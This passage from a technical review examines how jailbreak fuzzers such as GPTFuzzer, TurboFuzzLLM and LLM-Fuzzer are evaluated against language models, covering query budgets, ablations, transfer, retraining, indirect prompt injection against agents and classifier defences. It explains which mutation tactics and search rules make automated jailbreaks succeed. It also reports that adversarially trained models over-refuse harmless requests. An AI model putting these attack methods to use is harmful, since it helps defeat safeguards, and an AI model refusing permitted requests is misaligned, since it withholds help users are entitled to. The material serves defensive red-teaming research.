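8. Report the size of all three groups for every model, with the number of questions broken in each. Give the raw ASR on the full set and the rates of the fuzzer and the control on the resistant questions. Use the shared resistant set to compare models on difficult questions.

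For one model, the report might look like this invented example:

| Group | Questions | Broken by the control | Broken by the fuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered directly | 8 | – | – |
| Broken by a seed | 46 | – | – |
| Resistant | 46 | 10 | 21 |

The raw ASR, which includes the 54 already-broken questions, is 75%. On the resistant questions, the fuzzer reaches 46% and the control 22%. The raw figure indicates how exposed the model is, and comparing the other two helps show whether mutation was worth the queries.

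## Equal budgets, repeated runs and independent judging

A control without mutation measures what a fuzzer adds to its seeds. When two fuzzers are compared, the gap between them may also depend on how many queries each had, on luck in a single run, or on the judge. To compare TurboFuzzLLM with GPTFuzzer, Goel and colleagues gave each 4,000 queries for the 200 HarmBench questions, an average of 20 per question. On GPT-4o, TurboFuzzLLM succeeded on 98% of the questions and GPTFuzzer on 28%.

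The comparison was fair in several respects. Both fuzzers used the same mutator model, Mistral Large 2, and the same judge, a classifier from HarmBench. Goel and colleagues also added their engineering improvements to GPTFuzzer, including a rule that drops a question from the search as soon as a template succeeds on it. The query totals in the table are calculated from the paper's averages per jailbreak.

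| Target model | GPTFuzzer, success | TurboFuzzLLM, success | GPTFuzzer, total queries | TurboFuzzLLM, total queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28% | 98% | 4,106 | 3,981 |
| GPT-4o mini | 34% | 100% | 4,098 | 2,886 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 58% | 100% | 4,036 | 2,758 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 100% | 624 | 568 |
| Gemma 7B | 100% | 100% | 2,620 | 1,376 |
| Gemma 2B | 36% | 100% | 4,113 | 2,030 |

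On GPT-3.5 Turbo the two fuzzers are almost equal. The gap opens on the models where GPTFuzzer ran out of queries.

### Abandoning weak mutants early

GPTFuzzer tries each mutant on every question it has not yet broken. At 200 queries per mutant, a budget of 4,000 queries is enough for 20 mutants. Later mutants needed fewer queries because GPTFuzzer dropped the 56 questions it broke on GPT-4o, but it still can't have tested more than about 28 mutants. With the usual 77 initial templates, it would have stopped before trying a variant of each one, and it would have had almost no results to base its template selection on.

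TurboFuzzLLM shuffles the questions and drops a mutant after it fails on 10% of them, with a minimum of four failures and a maximum of 20. At the start of a run, a useless mutant therefore uses 20 queries instead of 200.

The rule also discards some useful mutants. If a mutant has a 5% chance of success on each question, the chance that it fails on all of the first 20 is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. At 10% per question, the chance of failing on all 20 is 12%.

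Abandoning a mutant early is usually worth the risk of discarding a useful one. Suppose that one mutant in ten works on 10% of the questions and the others never work. If a fuzzer that tests every mutant in full can test 20, about two of them will be useful. A fuzzer that abandons a mutant after 20 straight failures, and tests the rest in full, spends about 36 queries per mutant on average. With the same number of queries, it can try about 112 mutants, of which about 11 are useful, and it tests about ten of those in full. When Goel and colleagues turned off early abandonment in TurboFuzzLLM, its success rate on GPT-4o fell from 98% to 31%.

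### Success at different budgets

The 70-point gap between TurboFuzzLLM and GPTFuzzer on GPT-4o was measured with a budget of 4,000 queries. With a budget of 20,000, the gap shrank to 31 points, as GPTFuzzer succeeded on 69% of the questions and TurboFuzzLLM on all of them. TurboFuzzLLM finished after about 5,860 queries. On the June 2023 version of GPT-4, it succeeded on 80% of the questions with 4,000 queries and on all of them with about 8,000.

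The paper's other main measure, the average number of queries per jailbreak, adds little here. It is the total number of queries divided by the number of questions broken, so when both fuzzers use up the same budget, it only restates the success rates. It can also make a better result look worse. TurboFuzzLLM's average rose from 20 to 29 queries with the larger budget because the last few questions took more queries to break.

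A curve of success against queries avoids these problems. It shows each fuzzer's success rate at any budget and how many queries each needs to reach a given rate. The ranking can change as the budget grows, as it did in the TriageFuzz experiments. Chen and colleagues compared several attacks, including PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly improves a prompt, and TAP, which explores several lines of improvement and prunes the weak ones. On Gemma-2-9B, TAP led PAIR by eight percentage points after 10 queries and trailed it by two after 25. TAP's early lead had disappeared, but a two-point gap is only four questions, so PAIR may not actually have overtaken it.

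Chen and colleagues also summarize each curve by the area under it, which is the average success rate over all budgets from 0 to 100 queries. This average is higher when successes come early. Suppose fuzzer A breaks half of the questions after 10 queries and never breaks another, while fuzzer B breaks nothing until query 60 and then 90% at once. A scores 0.45 and B scores 0.36, but a tester should choose A only if the budget is small, such as 20 queries per question, and B if it is 100. Klees and colleagues give a similar example for crashes and conclude that the area can't replace the plot.

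### Counting calls to the target, the mutator and the judge

Target queries account for only part of a fuzzer's computation, because it also calls the mutator model to write templates and the judge to read replies. The proportions depend on the method. Nearly every target query needs its own rewrite in single-question mode, whereas one rewrite can serve 200 queries in multi-question mode. With early abandonment, 4,000 queries allow up to 200 mutants instead of 20 to 28, so TurboFuzzLLM may have made several times as many mutator calls as GPTFuzzer for the same number of target queries.

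A single total for target, mutator and judge calls would hide large differences in price. A small judge that runs locally costs almost nothing per reply, while a large commercial judge may cost more than the target. The best method also depends on which resource is scarce. Someone testing a commercial service with a strict rate limit will pay for extra mutator calls if they reduce the number of queries to the target, but a developer testing its own model may not. Reports should therefore give separate call and token counts for the target, the mutator and the judge.

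TriageFuzz's budget counts every query to the target but not the calls to the mutator or to the surrogate model that scores the prompts. This suits a method designed to use few target queries, but it doesn't measure the total resources used.

Yu and colleagues report both token and query counts for LLM-Fuzzer, which come to about 240 tokens per target query on Llama-2-7B-Chat. That seems too few to cover rewriting a template as well as the target model's prompt and reply, so the token count probably leaves something out. The paper also gives the budget of the multi-question runs as 50,000 queries in one place and 50,000 mutations in another. With 100 questions per mutant, 50,000 mutations would take five million queries. A budget of 50,000 queries is more plausible, but separate counts of queries and mutations would have made this clear.

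Comparisons of software fuzzers have similar problems with unequal budgets. In *SoK*, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) reviewed 150 papers published between 2018 and 2023 and found eight that divided computing resources unequally. In four of these, the new fuzzer had preparation time that didn't count towards its limit. The equivalent in jailbreak fuzzing would be testing the initial templates without counting those tests towards the budget.

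### Keeping the other conditions equal

Two fuzzers with the same budget may still start from different seeds. Schloegel and colleagues found a possible case when they tried to reproduce the results of eight papers. One of the fuzzers, PolyFuzz, tests programs written in more than one language. For one target, its published files contained 58 seeds for PolyFuzz and 39 for a competitor. Before any fuzzing, the larger set reached 814 transitions in the code and the smaller set reached 218. The developers replied that they had used the same seeds for all fuzzers but had not kept them, so nobody can check this claim.

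The version of a competing fuzzer can also affect a comparison. The paper on FuzzJIT, a fuzzer for the compilers inside web browsers, reports that it reaches up to 33% more code coverage than Fuzzilli. Schloegel and colleagues found that it reached 2% to 12% less. They suspect that the original comparison used an outdated version of Fuzzilli, although FuzzJIT was built on a newer one.

Testers comparing jailbreak fuzzers should give each one the same templates, questions, mutator model and dated version of the target. The mutator is easy to overlook. GPTFuzzer originally used ChatGPT to rewrite templates, so its results with Mistral Large 2 as the mutator aren't directly comparable with those from 2023. With a commercial target, testers should also alternate between fuzzers rather than run them in separate weeks, so that any unannounced change to the service affects them all.

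### What a single run can show

Goel and colleagues also tested reduced versions of TurboFuzzLLM on GPT-4o, each with the same 200 questions and 4,000 queries, and report one result for each version.

| Version | Questions broken |
|---|---|
| Complete TurboFuzzLLM | 98% |
| Without the operator that adds text at the end | 95% |
| Without the few-shot operator | 93% |
| Without the fixed-prefix operator | 83% |
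| Without the refusal-suppression operator | 69% |
| Without the transfer operator | 61% |
| Without all five of these operators | 54% |
| Tree search instead of the bandit for templates | 72% |
| Random choice instead of Q-learning for operators | 75% |
| Without either new selection policy | 76% |
| Without the warm-up | 93% |
| Without early abandonment | 31% |
| Without the warm-up or early abandonment | 42% |
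| GPTFuzzer | 28% |

The results for the selection policies are puzzling. Replacing the template policy lowered the success rate by 26 percentage points, and replacing the operator policy lowered it by 23. If the two worked independently, replacing both should have lowered it by about 49 points, to 49%. The actual rate was 76%, slightly higher than with either replacement alone.

One explanation is that the policies work only as a pair, so that losing one is as bad as losing both. The other is noise. In the LLM-Fuzzer experiments, top-5 ASR had a standard deviation of about 3.6 points between runs. If TurboFuzzLLM's runs varied that much, two single runs would have to differ by about 10 points to rule out chance, so the differences between 72%, 75% and 76% could be due to chance. The 27-point gap between the expected 49% and the observed 76% would still exceed the margin of error for that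 calculation, which would be about 14 points. If the standard deviation were 7 points, chance could explain that gap too.

A standard deviation of 7 is possible because these runs were much shorter than LLM-Fuzzer's, and a single good mutant found early can break dozens of questions. Goel and colleagues would have to repeat all four versions several times to find out whether the policies depend on each other.

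The figures for early abandonment look just as odd, because the version without it did worse than the one that also lacked the warm-up. The warm-up probably explains this. It tries the unmodified templates on all the questions, and early abandonment keeps it short. Without that rule, each template takes up to 200 queries. The run that scored 31% used about 4,070 queries and broke 62 questions, so it can't have tried more than about 29 templates. If the pool held 77, the budget ran out before the fuzzer had changed any of them.

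In that case, the 31% would be the success rate of unmodified templates. GPTFuzzer spent about as many queries on mutants and reached 28%, so its mutations would have added nothing at this budget. Unmodified templates would also have broken at least 58 of the 196 questions that the complete TurboFuzzLLM broke.

Comparing runs without the warm-up gives a better measure of the effect of early abandonment. In those runs, TurboFuzzLLM broke 93% of the questions with early abandonment and 42% without it. A 51-point gap is very unlikely to be noise, so early abandonment seems to be the most valuable of the changes, though less valuable than the drop to 31% suggests.

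Small differences in such a long table are especially unreliable. If none of the changes had any effect, and each of the 12 reduced versions were tested against the complete one at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive could be as high as 46%. Schloegel and colleagues recommend methods that correct for this, such as Dunnett's, which compares several versions with a single reference.

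A random control can overturn a good result, so it is also worth repeating. DARWIN, a 2023 software fuzzer whose paper won a distinguished paper award, uses an evolutionary method to learn which mutations to favour. Schloegel and colleagues replaced the learned preferences with random ones and found no statistically significant difference in code coverage. TurboFuzzLLM's Q-learning beat random choice by 23 points, which is encouraging, but the comparison rests on one run of each version.

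### Checking LLM-Fuzzer's averages

Yu and colleagues report averages and standard deviations over five runs, each on 100 questions. An average over five such runs must be a multiple of 0.2, but the 96.85 reported for gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 and at least one other average are not.

| Reported average | Possible with five runs of 100 questions? |
|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, separate searches: 96.85 | no |
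| gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, best template: 89.20 | yes |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, best five: 93.14 | no |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, separate searches: 90.00 | yes |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, best template: 57.82 | no |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, best five: 85.02 | no |

The average of 90.00 has a standard deviation of 1.41, which would fit five runs scoring 88, 89, 90, 91 and 92. But none of the averages in the paper's comparison of selection rules and mutation operators is a multiple of 0.2, as the average of five whole numbers would be.

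A different number of runs is not a convincing explanation, because an average of 85.02 would take at least 40 runs of 100 questions. The researchers may have left out missing or invalid replies, so that some runs had fewer than 100 results, or averaged in some other way. Each reported average is within 0.1 points of a possible value, so the averages may be only slightly off.

The discrepancy matters more for the standard deviations, which determine whether a four-point lead counts as evidence. Readers can't be sure what the spread describes without knowing what the researchers averaged. Reporting the number of questions broken in each run would take one line per experiment and let anyone recalculate both figures.

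### How many runs, and which test

Comparing single runs can rank two fuzzers in the wrong order. Klees and colleagues saw one AFL run find just over 1,200 crashing inputs in nm, while one AFLFast run found about 800. Across 30 runs, AFLFast's median was almost three times AFL's. Even 30 runs may not be enough to show which fuzzer is better. On gif2png, an image converter, AFLFast had a median of 51 crashes and AFL 39, but the difference was not statistically significant.

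Klees and colleagues therefore recommended many runs, a statistical test and several sets of seeds. Six years later, Schloegel and colleagues found that 63% of the papers in their review used no statistical test, and that 55% had fewer than ten runs in at least one experiment.

Some of the tests that researchers used had too few runs to show a statistically significant difference. The Mann-Whitney test, the usual choice, uses only the order of the results. Three runs of one fuzzer and three of another can fall into 20 possible orders, and in two of these one fuzzer wins every comparison. A result that one-sided would therefore occur by chance 10% of the time, which is above the 5% limit. With five runs each, there are 252 orders, and the probability is 0.8%.

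Schloegel and colleagues recommend permutation or bootstrap tests instead, which use the size of the differences as well as their order. A permutation test repeatedly reassigns the results to the two fuzzers and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the observed one. But six results can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so this test has the same limit with three runs per fuzzer. More runs solve this, and Schloegel and colleagues advise at least ten.

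Ten runs of each method is about right for the closest comparison in the LLM-Fuzzer paper, between MCTS-Explore and UCB. MCTS-Explore's best template led UCB's by four points, with a standard deviation of about three. To have an 80% chance of confirming a true lead of that size, a tester would need nine or ten runs of each, or about a million queries in total at 50,000 per run. For a two-point lead, the tester would need about 35 runs of each. Ten runs each of TurboFuzzLLM and GPTFuzzer would take only 80,000 queries in total at the budget Goel and colleagues used.

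Switching off random sampling, as Chen and colleagues did for TriageFuzz, doesn't remove the need for repeated runs. The tester can vary the order of the questions or the wording of the mutator's instructions between runs to see how stable the result is.

### Comparing fuzzers question by question

Jailbreak fuzzers have an advantage over software fuzzers here, because two of them can be compared question by question. McNemar's test uses only the questions that exactly one of the two fuzzers broke. Suppose two fuzzers break 144 and 152 of the same 200 questions, matching the 72% and 76% in the ablation. If the better one broke everything the other did and eight more, the probability of a split at least this uneven by chance is about 0.8%. If it broke 18 questions that the other missed but missed 10 that the other broke, the probability is about 19%. The totals are the same in both cases,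 so researchers need to publish the result for every question.

The test assumes that the questions are independent, which is reasonable for single-question searches that each start from a fresh pool. In multi-question mode, one lucky mutant can succeed on 20 questions at once, so those 20 successes are not independent. A p-value of 0.8% would then show only that one run beat another, not that the fuzzer behind it is better.

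To compare the two fuzzers themselves, the tester can run each one ten times and record the share of runs in which it jailbreaks the model on each question. The tester then averages the difference between the two shares over all questions. A bootstrap that resamples whole runs gives the margin of error for this set of questions, and resampling the questions as well extends the result to similar questions. The tester should report the size of the difference alongside the p-value, because with enough runs even a lead of half a percentage point becomes statistically significant.

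### Judging the final results again

Goel and colleagues used the same classifier to guide the search and to score its results, so any classifier errors that the search exploited also count as successes in the final result.

Schloegel and colleagues found a close parallel in FishFuzz, a software fuzzer that tracked coverage of both the tested program and the error-checking code the compiler had added to it. FishFuzz kept inputs that reached new parts of the added code, while its competitors discarded them. The evaluation measured every fuzzer's coverage with FishFuzz's own version of the program. On cxxfilt, the FishFuzz variant based on AFL++ appeared to cover 8.44% more than AFL++ itself. With a neutral measurement, the lead shrank to 1.69%.

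In the TurboFuzzLLM comparison, both fuzzers used the same judge, which scored about 4,000 GPT-4o replies for each. If its error rate was the same for both, they would have had similar numbers of false successes, so judging errors are unlikely to explain the 70-point gap between their success rates. Such errors could still inflate both rates, and they could favour one fuzzer if its templates produced more replies that the judge misclassifies.

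A second judge that played no part in the search can check the final successes. It should be a different kind of model with different training data, because two similar judges may make the same mistakes. Yu and colleagues suggest combining several models to improve the fuzzer's own judge. That could help the search, but those models could no longer score the results independently.

People can also check the successes. The two fuzzers jailbroke GPT-4o on 196 and 56 questions. One person could check all 252 replies in less than half a day at the pace of the four researchers who labelled 7,700 replies for LLM-Fuzzer's judge, about 640 per person per day. The raters shouldn't know which fuzzer produced each reply.

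The replies marked as failures need checking too, because the judge may miss more jailbreaks from one fuzzer than from the other. There are thousands of these replies, so raters check a random sample. If they find no jailbreak among 300 of them, the true share is probably below 1%. Even so, 3,800 failures could include up to 38 missed jailbreaks, though the fuzzer may have succeeded later on some of the same questions.

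Checking successes only at the end can underestimate fuzzers that drop a question once it appears broken. After a false success, the fuzzer never returns to the question, although it might have found a real jailbreak with the rest of its budget. An additional judge could confirm each success before the fuzzer drops the question. This takes only one extra call per apparent success, a few hundred in a run of 4,000 queries, but the final scoring then needs a different judge, because the additional one has become part of the search.

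## What the templates found show about new questions, other models and retrained models

A fuzzing run produces templates as well as a success rate, and what the templates show about a model depends on how the tester uses them next. Suppose the book club letter has made the bookshop assistant name the murderer. If the same letter also gets it to reveal the motive, the weakness extends beyond one question. If the letter works on another shop's assistant, the two models share the weakness. If the shop retrains its assistant and a fresh search finds nothing, the training has done more than teach it to recognise the letter. A good result in one of these tests doesn't guarantee a good result in the others.

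### New questions on the same model

TurboFuzzLLM found its templates using 200 HarmBench questions. Goel and colleagues then tested them, without further changes, on the 100 questions of *JailbreakBench* (2024), another public set of harmful requests.

| Target model | Templates from the search | ASR, all templates | ASR, best template | ASR, best five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38 | 97% | 69% | 92% |
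| GPT-4o mini | 28 | 95% | 76% | 93% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 26 | 99% | 82% | 98% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12 | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 30 | 100% | 75% | 98% |
| Gemma 2B | 27 | 99% | 84% | 99% |

Each full collection of templates broke at least 95% of the questions. A question counts as broken if any template in the collection works, which on GPT-4o means up to 38 attempts per question. The original search used only about 20 queries per question. On GPT-4o, the five best templates broke 92% of the questions with at most five attempts per question.

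The results for the best templates are probably a little too high. TurboFuzzLLM abandons weak templates early and drops questions once they are broken, so its search doesn't measure each template's full success rate. Goel and colleagues therefore probably ranked the templates by their results on the 100 new questions, and the highest of 38 measured rates likely includes some luck. A typical template does much worse. On Gemma 7B, 971 prompts succeeded in this test. If the researchers combined all 30 templates with all 100 questions, the average template broke about 32% of the questions, compared with 75% for the best.

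Some of the questions may not have been new. According to *JailbreakBench*, 27 of its 100 questions come from a 2023 collection that HarmBench later absorbed, 18 come from AdvBench and 55 are original. Up to 27 could therefore have been used in the search. On GPT-4o mini, the model with the lowest success rate, the templates must have worked for at least 68 of the other 73 questions (93%), even if they worked for all 27. The overlap therefore hardly changes the overall result, but it matters more for single templates. The best template's 69% on GPT-4o could be as low as 58% on the other 73 questions.

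A bigger problem is that Goel and colleagues don't report how many of the 100 questions each model answers when asked directly or inside an unmodified initial template. The test shows that the templates work on other questions, but without this baseline it can't show how much of that success is due to fuzzing.

### The same templates on other models

Yu and colleagues designed a search to find templates that work on several models. In the 2023 version, they sent every mutant to ChatGPT, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B with the same 100 questions. This took 300 queries per mutant, so their budget of 80,000 queries was enough for about 266 mutants. A mutant joined the seed pool only if it jailbroke each model on at least one question. In 2024, they raised the budget to 150,000 queries, or 500 mutants, and gave no reward to a mutant that failed on every question for any one of the three models.

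Under this rule, a mutant that jailbreaks Vicuna-7B on 90 of 100 questions, ChatGPT on 80 and Llama-2-7B-Chat on none scores zero. One that succeeds on 40, 30 and two scores 24%, its average over the three models. Llama-2-7B-Chat, the most resistant of the three, therefore has the greatest influence on which templates are kept.

After the 2023 search, the researchers took the five templates with the highest average success rates and tested them on 100 more questions from the same source.

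| Target model, not part of the search | Top-5 ASR in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B, Baichuan-13B | 100% |
| PaLM 2 | over 96% |
| ChatGLM2-6B, Claude 2 | over 90% |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | about 80% |
| GPT-4, Bard | over 60% |

Both the questions and the models were new in this test, so either could have caused a failure. The result for Llama-2-70b-chat is the most informative, because Masterkey's rewritten templates mostly failed on the Llama-2 models. The search included a smaller model from the same family and evidently found weaknesses that the 70b model shares. On the commercial models, the best hand-written templates came second to GPTFuzzer's, so part of GPTFuzzer's success on those models may come from techniques that already worked before the search.

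The 2024 test covered twelve models that were not used in the search, with five runs. The top-5 ASR exceeded 80% on seven of them: Vicuna-13B, Baichuan-13B, ChatGLM2-6B, two larger Llama-2 models, Claude 1.2 and PaLM 2. The best single template exceeded 40% on eight models. Claude 2 is not among the seven, although the 2023 templates had exceeded 90% on it. The earlier test used Claude's website, so the two tests may not have used the same version or settings.

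The templates did worst on Gemini 1.0, then a very recent model from Google. Yu and colleagues suggest that Google had tested it extensively against such attacks. That is plausible, but Gemini may also have differed more than the other targets did from the three models used in the search. A fresh search on Gemini would help separate the two explanations. If it succeeded easily, Gemini would be no more resistant than the other models, and the old templates would have been a poor fit for it.

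The transfer tests also don't compare the three-model search with a search of the same size on a single model, so it is unclear how much the special reward rule contributed.

### Retraining Gemma 7B

Yu and colleagues proposed that developers add LLM-Fuzzer's templates to their training data and use the fuzzer to stress-test the trained model. Goel and colleagues tried both with TurboFuzzLLM on Gemma 7B. They collected 1,171 prompts that had jailbroken the model, paired each with a safe reply Gemma had given to the same question, and trained the model on these pairs.

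| Test | Original Gemma 7B | Retrained Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh search on 200 HarmBench questions, ASR | 100% | 26% |
| Queries per question broken in that search | 6.9 | 75.9 |
| Old templates on 100 JailbreakBench questions, ASR | 100% | 35% |
| Best old template | 75% | 16% |
| Best five old templates | 98% | 30% |

The JailbreakBench test mostly measures whether the model learned to refuse prompts it had seen in training, so the drop from 100% to 35% is not evidence that the training generalises. Of the 1,171 training prompts, 971 came from this same test. The old templates had succeeded on all 100 questions, so the training data included at least one successful prompt for every question, and almost ten on average.

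By that standard, 35% is rather high. Either the model still answered some of the prompts it had trained on, or it now answered some that had failed before. The published figures don't separate these cases, but they show that training on successful prompts doesn't reliably prevent jailbreaks, even ones that use the same templates and questions.

The fresh search is better evidence because TurboFuzzLLM could write new templates for the retrained model. It jailbroke the model on 52 questions with 26 templates, an average of two questions per template. Before the training, 30 templates had worked on all 200 questions between them, an average of almost seven each. The training seems to have removed broad weaknesses, so the templates that still work mostly do so on only a few questions.

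But the training data also included all 200 questions, because the other 200 training prompts came from the original search, one for each HarmBench question. The model could have learned to refuse these particular requests in any wording without getting better at refusing others.

| | Templates from the training data | New templates |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the training data | 35% | 26% |
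| New questions | not tested | not tested |

A stronger experiment would split the questions into two groups before the first search. The researchers would train the model only on successful prompts from one group and then run a new search on the other. They would also run that search on the original model to check that the second group wasn't harder.

The remaining 26% is uncertain as well. It comes from one search of about 3,950 queries, and a longer search would probably break more questions. But if the judge wrongly flagged 1.3% of harmless replies, those errors alone could produce 52 false successes.

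### Refusals of harmless requests

A model that refused everything would score 0% in both of these tests. To rule this out, the researchers would need to ask the retrained model harmless questions, both directly and inside the templates. The retrained bookshop assistant, for example, should still answer "When was the novel published?" even inside the book club letter. Goel and colleagues report no test of harmless requests, so their results don't show how much of the improvement comes from the model refusing more requests of every kind, including harmless ones from ordinary users.

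Other experiments suggest that training on adversarial prompts can make a model refuse many more harmless ones. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained two models, with 8 and 3 billion parameters, on adversarial prompts alone. On one standard set of jailbreaks, the larger model's ASR fell from 11.5% to 2–3%, depending on how the researchers chose the training prompts. But its refusal rate rose from 20–22% to 74–84% on harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, and from 4.5% to 32–36% on plain harmless prompts. The smaller model became even more restrictive. A control run showed that the adversarial data caused the increase, rather than the fine-tuning method.

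*CHASE* (2026) describes a similar trade-off. Its training used rewritten requests that an attacking model had found by trial and error, without fixed templates. The defended model then resisted kinds of attack absent from its training, but it refused 44.4% of 250 safe prompts. It mostly refused fiction, role play and requests presented as games, which are also common in jailbreak templates. Training on fuzzing output could have the same effect if the model learns to refuse because of the fictional setting instead of the harmful question.

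Developers can try to prevent this by putting harmless questions into the same templates and pairing them with helpful answers. Goel and colleagues describe no such examples in their training set.

### Fuzzers on newer models

Most results from 2026 still concern older or small models. Shen and colleagues compared their own fuzzer with GPTFuzzer and TurboFuzzLLM on twelve open models, from Llama 2 to the 2025 models Gemma 3 and Qwen3. Each fuzzer could make 100 mutants and try them on 520 questions. GPTFuzzer's top-5 ASR averaged about 89% and TurboFuzzLLM's about 84%. The limit applied to mutants rather than queries, so TurboFuzzLLM gained little from abandoning weak mutants early. Eleven of the twelve models answered fewer than 3% of the questions when asked directly, so few of these successes would have occurred without a jailbreak.

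In the *NeuronFuzz* experiments, LLM-Fuzzer succeeded on only about half of the questions against the two newest open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-E4B. Two separate safety classifiers assessed every reply.

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) compares GPTFuzzer with other attacks on six models. It also reports how often each model answers the plain question in single and repeated attempts.

| Target model | Plain question, one attempt | Plain question, most attempts | GPTFuzzer |
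|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | about 31% | 94% | 73% |
| Llama 2 | about 3% | 9% | 39% |
| Llama 3 | about 7% | 26% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5 | about 31% | 63% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | about 5% | 8% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | about 3% | 6% | 1% |

On Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, GPTFuzzer's templates did no better than the plain question, though the difference was only a few questions. On Vicuna, repeating the question succeeded on more questions than GPTFuzzer did.

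The paper reports the same rate for GPTFuzzer's average attempt as for its best result within the query limit, which suggests that each question received only one prompt. These rates therefore shouldn't be read as the results of full searches. The 1% on Claude Sonnet 4 may show how well a finished template works, and a search with hundreds of queries on that model could do better.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports other automated attacks on more recent Claude models. A reply counted as a jailbreak if at least four of five judges found it harmful. About 50,000 attempts with fixed methods of disguising a request produced 80 jailbreaks on Opus 4.8 and 17 on Fable 5. Attacks that adapted to the model's replies had much higher success rates on both models. These rates are shares of attempts, so they aren't comparable with the shares of questions above.

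In the two types of attack that the researchers ran on all three models, 5.8% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, 2.7% against Fable 5 and 8.2% against Fable 5.1, the newest. An update can therefore undo part of an earlier improvement, so a developer can't assume that resistance measured on one version will carry over to the next.

### Agents

Fuzzing of AI agents, which use tools such as browsers and email, usually tests for indirect prompt injection. The tester hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page, and checks whether the agent follows them. The user's request is harmless, and the attack succeeds when the agent takes an unwanted action rather than when it gives a forbidden answer.

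A fuzzer can observe more in an agent than in a chatbot. *VeriGrey* (2026) records the sequence of tools an agent calls and uses it to guide the search, much as AFL uses the path through a program. If a hidden instruction makes the bookshop's agent open the customer database but not send anything from it, the sequence shows partial progress that judging only the final outcome would miss.

*In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers* (2025) tests agents inside a real browser and uses a language model to write the mutations. The paper contrasts this approach with AgentFuzzer, an earlier black-box tool that is closer to GPTFuzzer because it mutates a collection of initial attacks and chooses among them by tree search.

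The similarly named AgentFuzz looks for faults in the software around the model. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), it found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 20 open-source agents, including ways to inject code or database commands. Developers can fix these by changing the agent's code, whereas a jailbreak exploits the model's learned behaviour. The number of vulnerabilities therefore doesn't indicate how often a jailbreak template would work, and neither does a success rate for prompt injection.

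### Models behind classifiers

Many commercial services also use classifiers that check the user's prompt, the model's reply or both, so a template must get past these as well as the model's safety training. If one mutant in ten gets past the training, one in 100 gets past the classifiers, and the two are independent, then one in 1,000 gets past both. A search with 500 queries would have about a 39% chance of finding such a mutant, but would almost certainly succeed if there were no classifiers.

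Success rates for the model alone therefore can't be applied to the complete service. *DoubtProbe* (2026) tests a complete system with LLM-Fuzzer and counts a prompt as a jailbreak only if the defence lets it through and a judge finds that the reply answers the question. The fuzzer searches for templates with the defence already in place, which is a harder test of the defence than replaying templates found without it.

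*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a more efficient version of Anthropic's classifiers. It relies on human testers to assess robustness, and government institutes in Britain and the United States also tested versions of the system. Automated search has succeeded against Anthropic's classifiers too. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported this in 2026, and *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found the same on Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. This search used a different method from GPTFuzzer and its successors, so it doesn't show how well they would do against these classifiers.

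The British institute's other results suggest that jailbreaks have become harder to find but remain possible. Computer Weekly reports that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many requests, rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. The testers could still bypass every system they tested in some way. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a test in which a custom algorithm sent thousands of automated prompts to an unnamed system until it gave dangerous instructions. The team also got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Hours of expert work are a useful measure of difficulty, but they can't be converted into an ASR or a number of queries.

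### Success rates with no current counterpart

Several of the best-known template-fuzzer results have no known equivalent on current commercial models. The table lists the closest results on newer models.

| Published result | Closest newer result | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-Fuzzer broke 97% and 90% of questions that had resisted every seed, on gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 and Llama-2-7B-Chat | 48% on GPT-OSS-20B and 49% on Gemma-4-E4B | small open models |
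| GPTFuzzer's templates broke over 90% of questions on Claude 2 and over 60% on GPT-4 | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4 | probably one prompt per question instead of five |
| TurboFuzzLLM broke 98% of questions on GPT-4o with 4,000 queries | average top-5 ASR of about 84% on twelve open models | different questions, budget and measure |
| TurboFuzzLLM's ASR on Gemma 7B fell from 100% to 26% after retraining | none | – |

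Repeating the three-model transfer search on current systems would work only if the fuzzer still had some successes against the most resistant of the three. If that model answered one prompt in 10,000, and successes were independent, only about 1% of mutants would get it to answer at least one of the 100 questions. About five of the 500 mutants in the 2024 design would then earn a reward, which would give the selection rule very little feedback.
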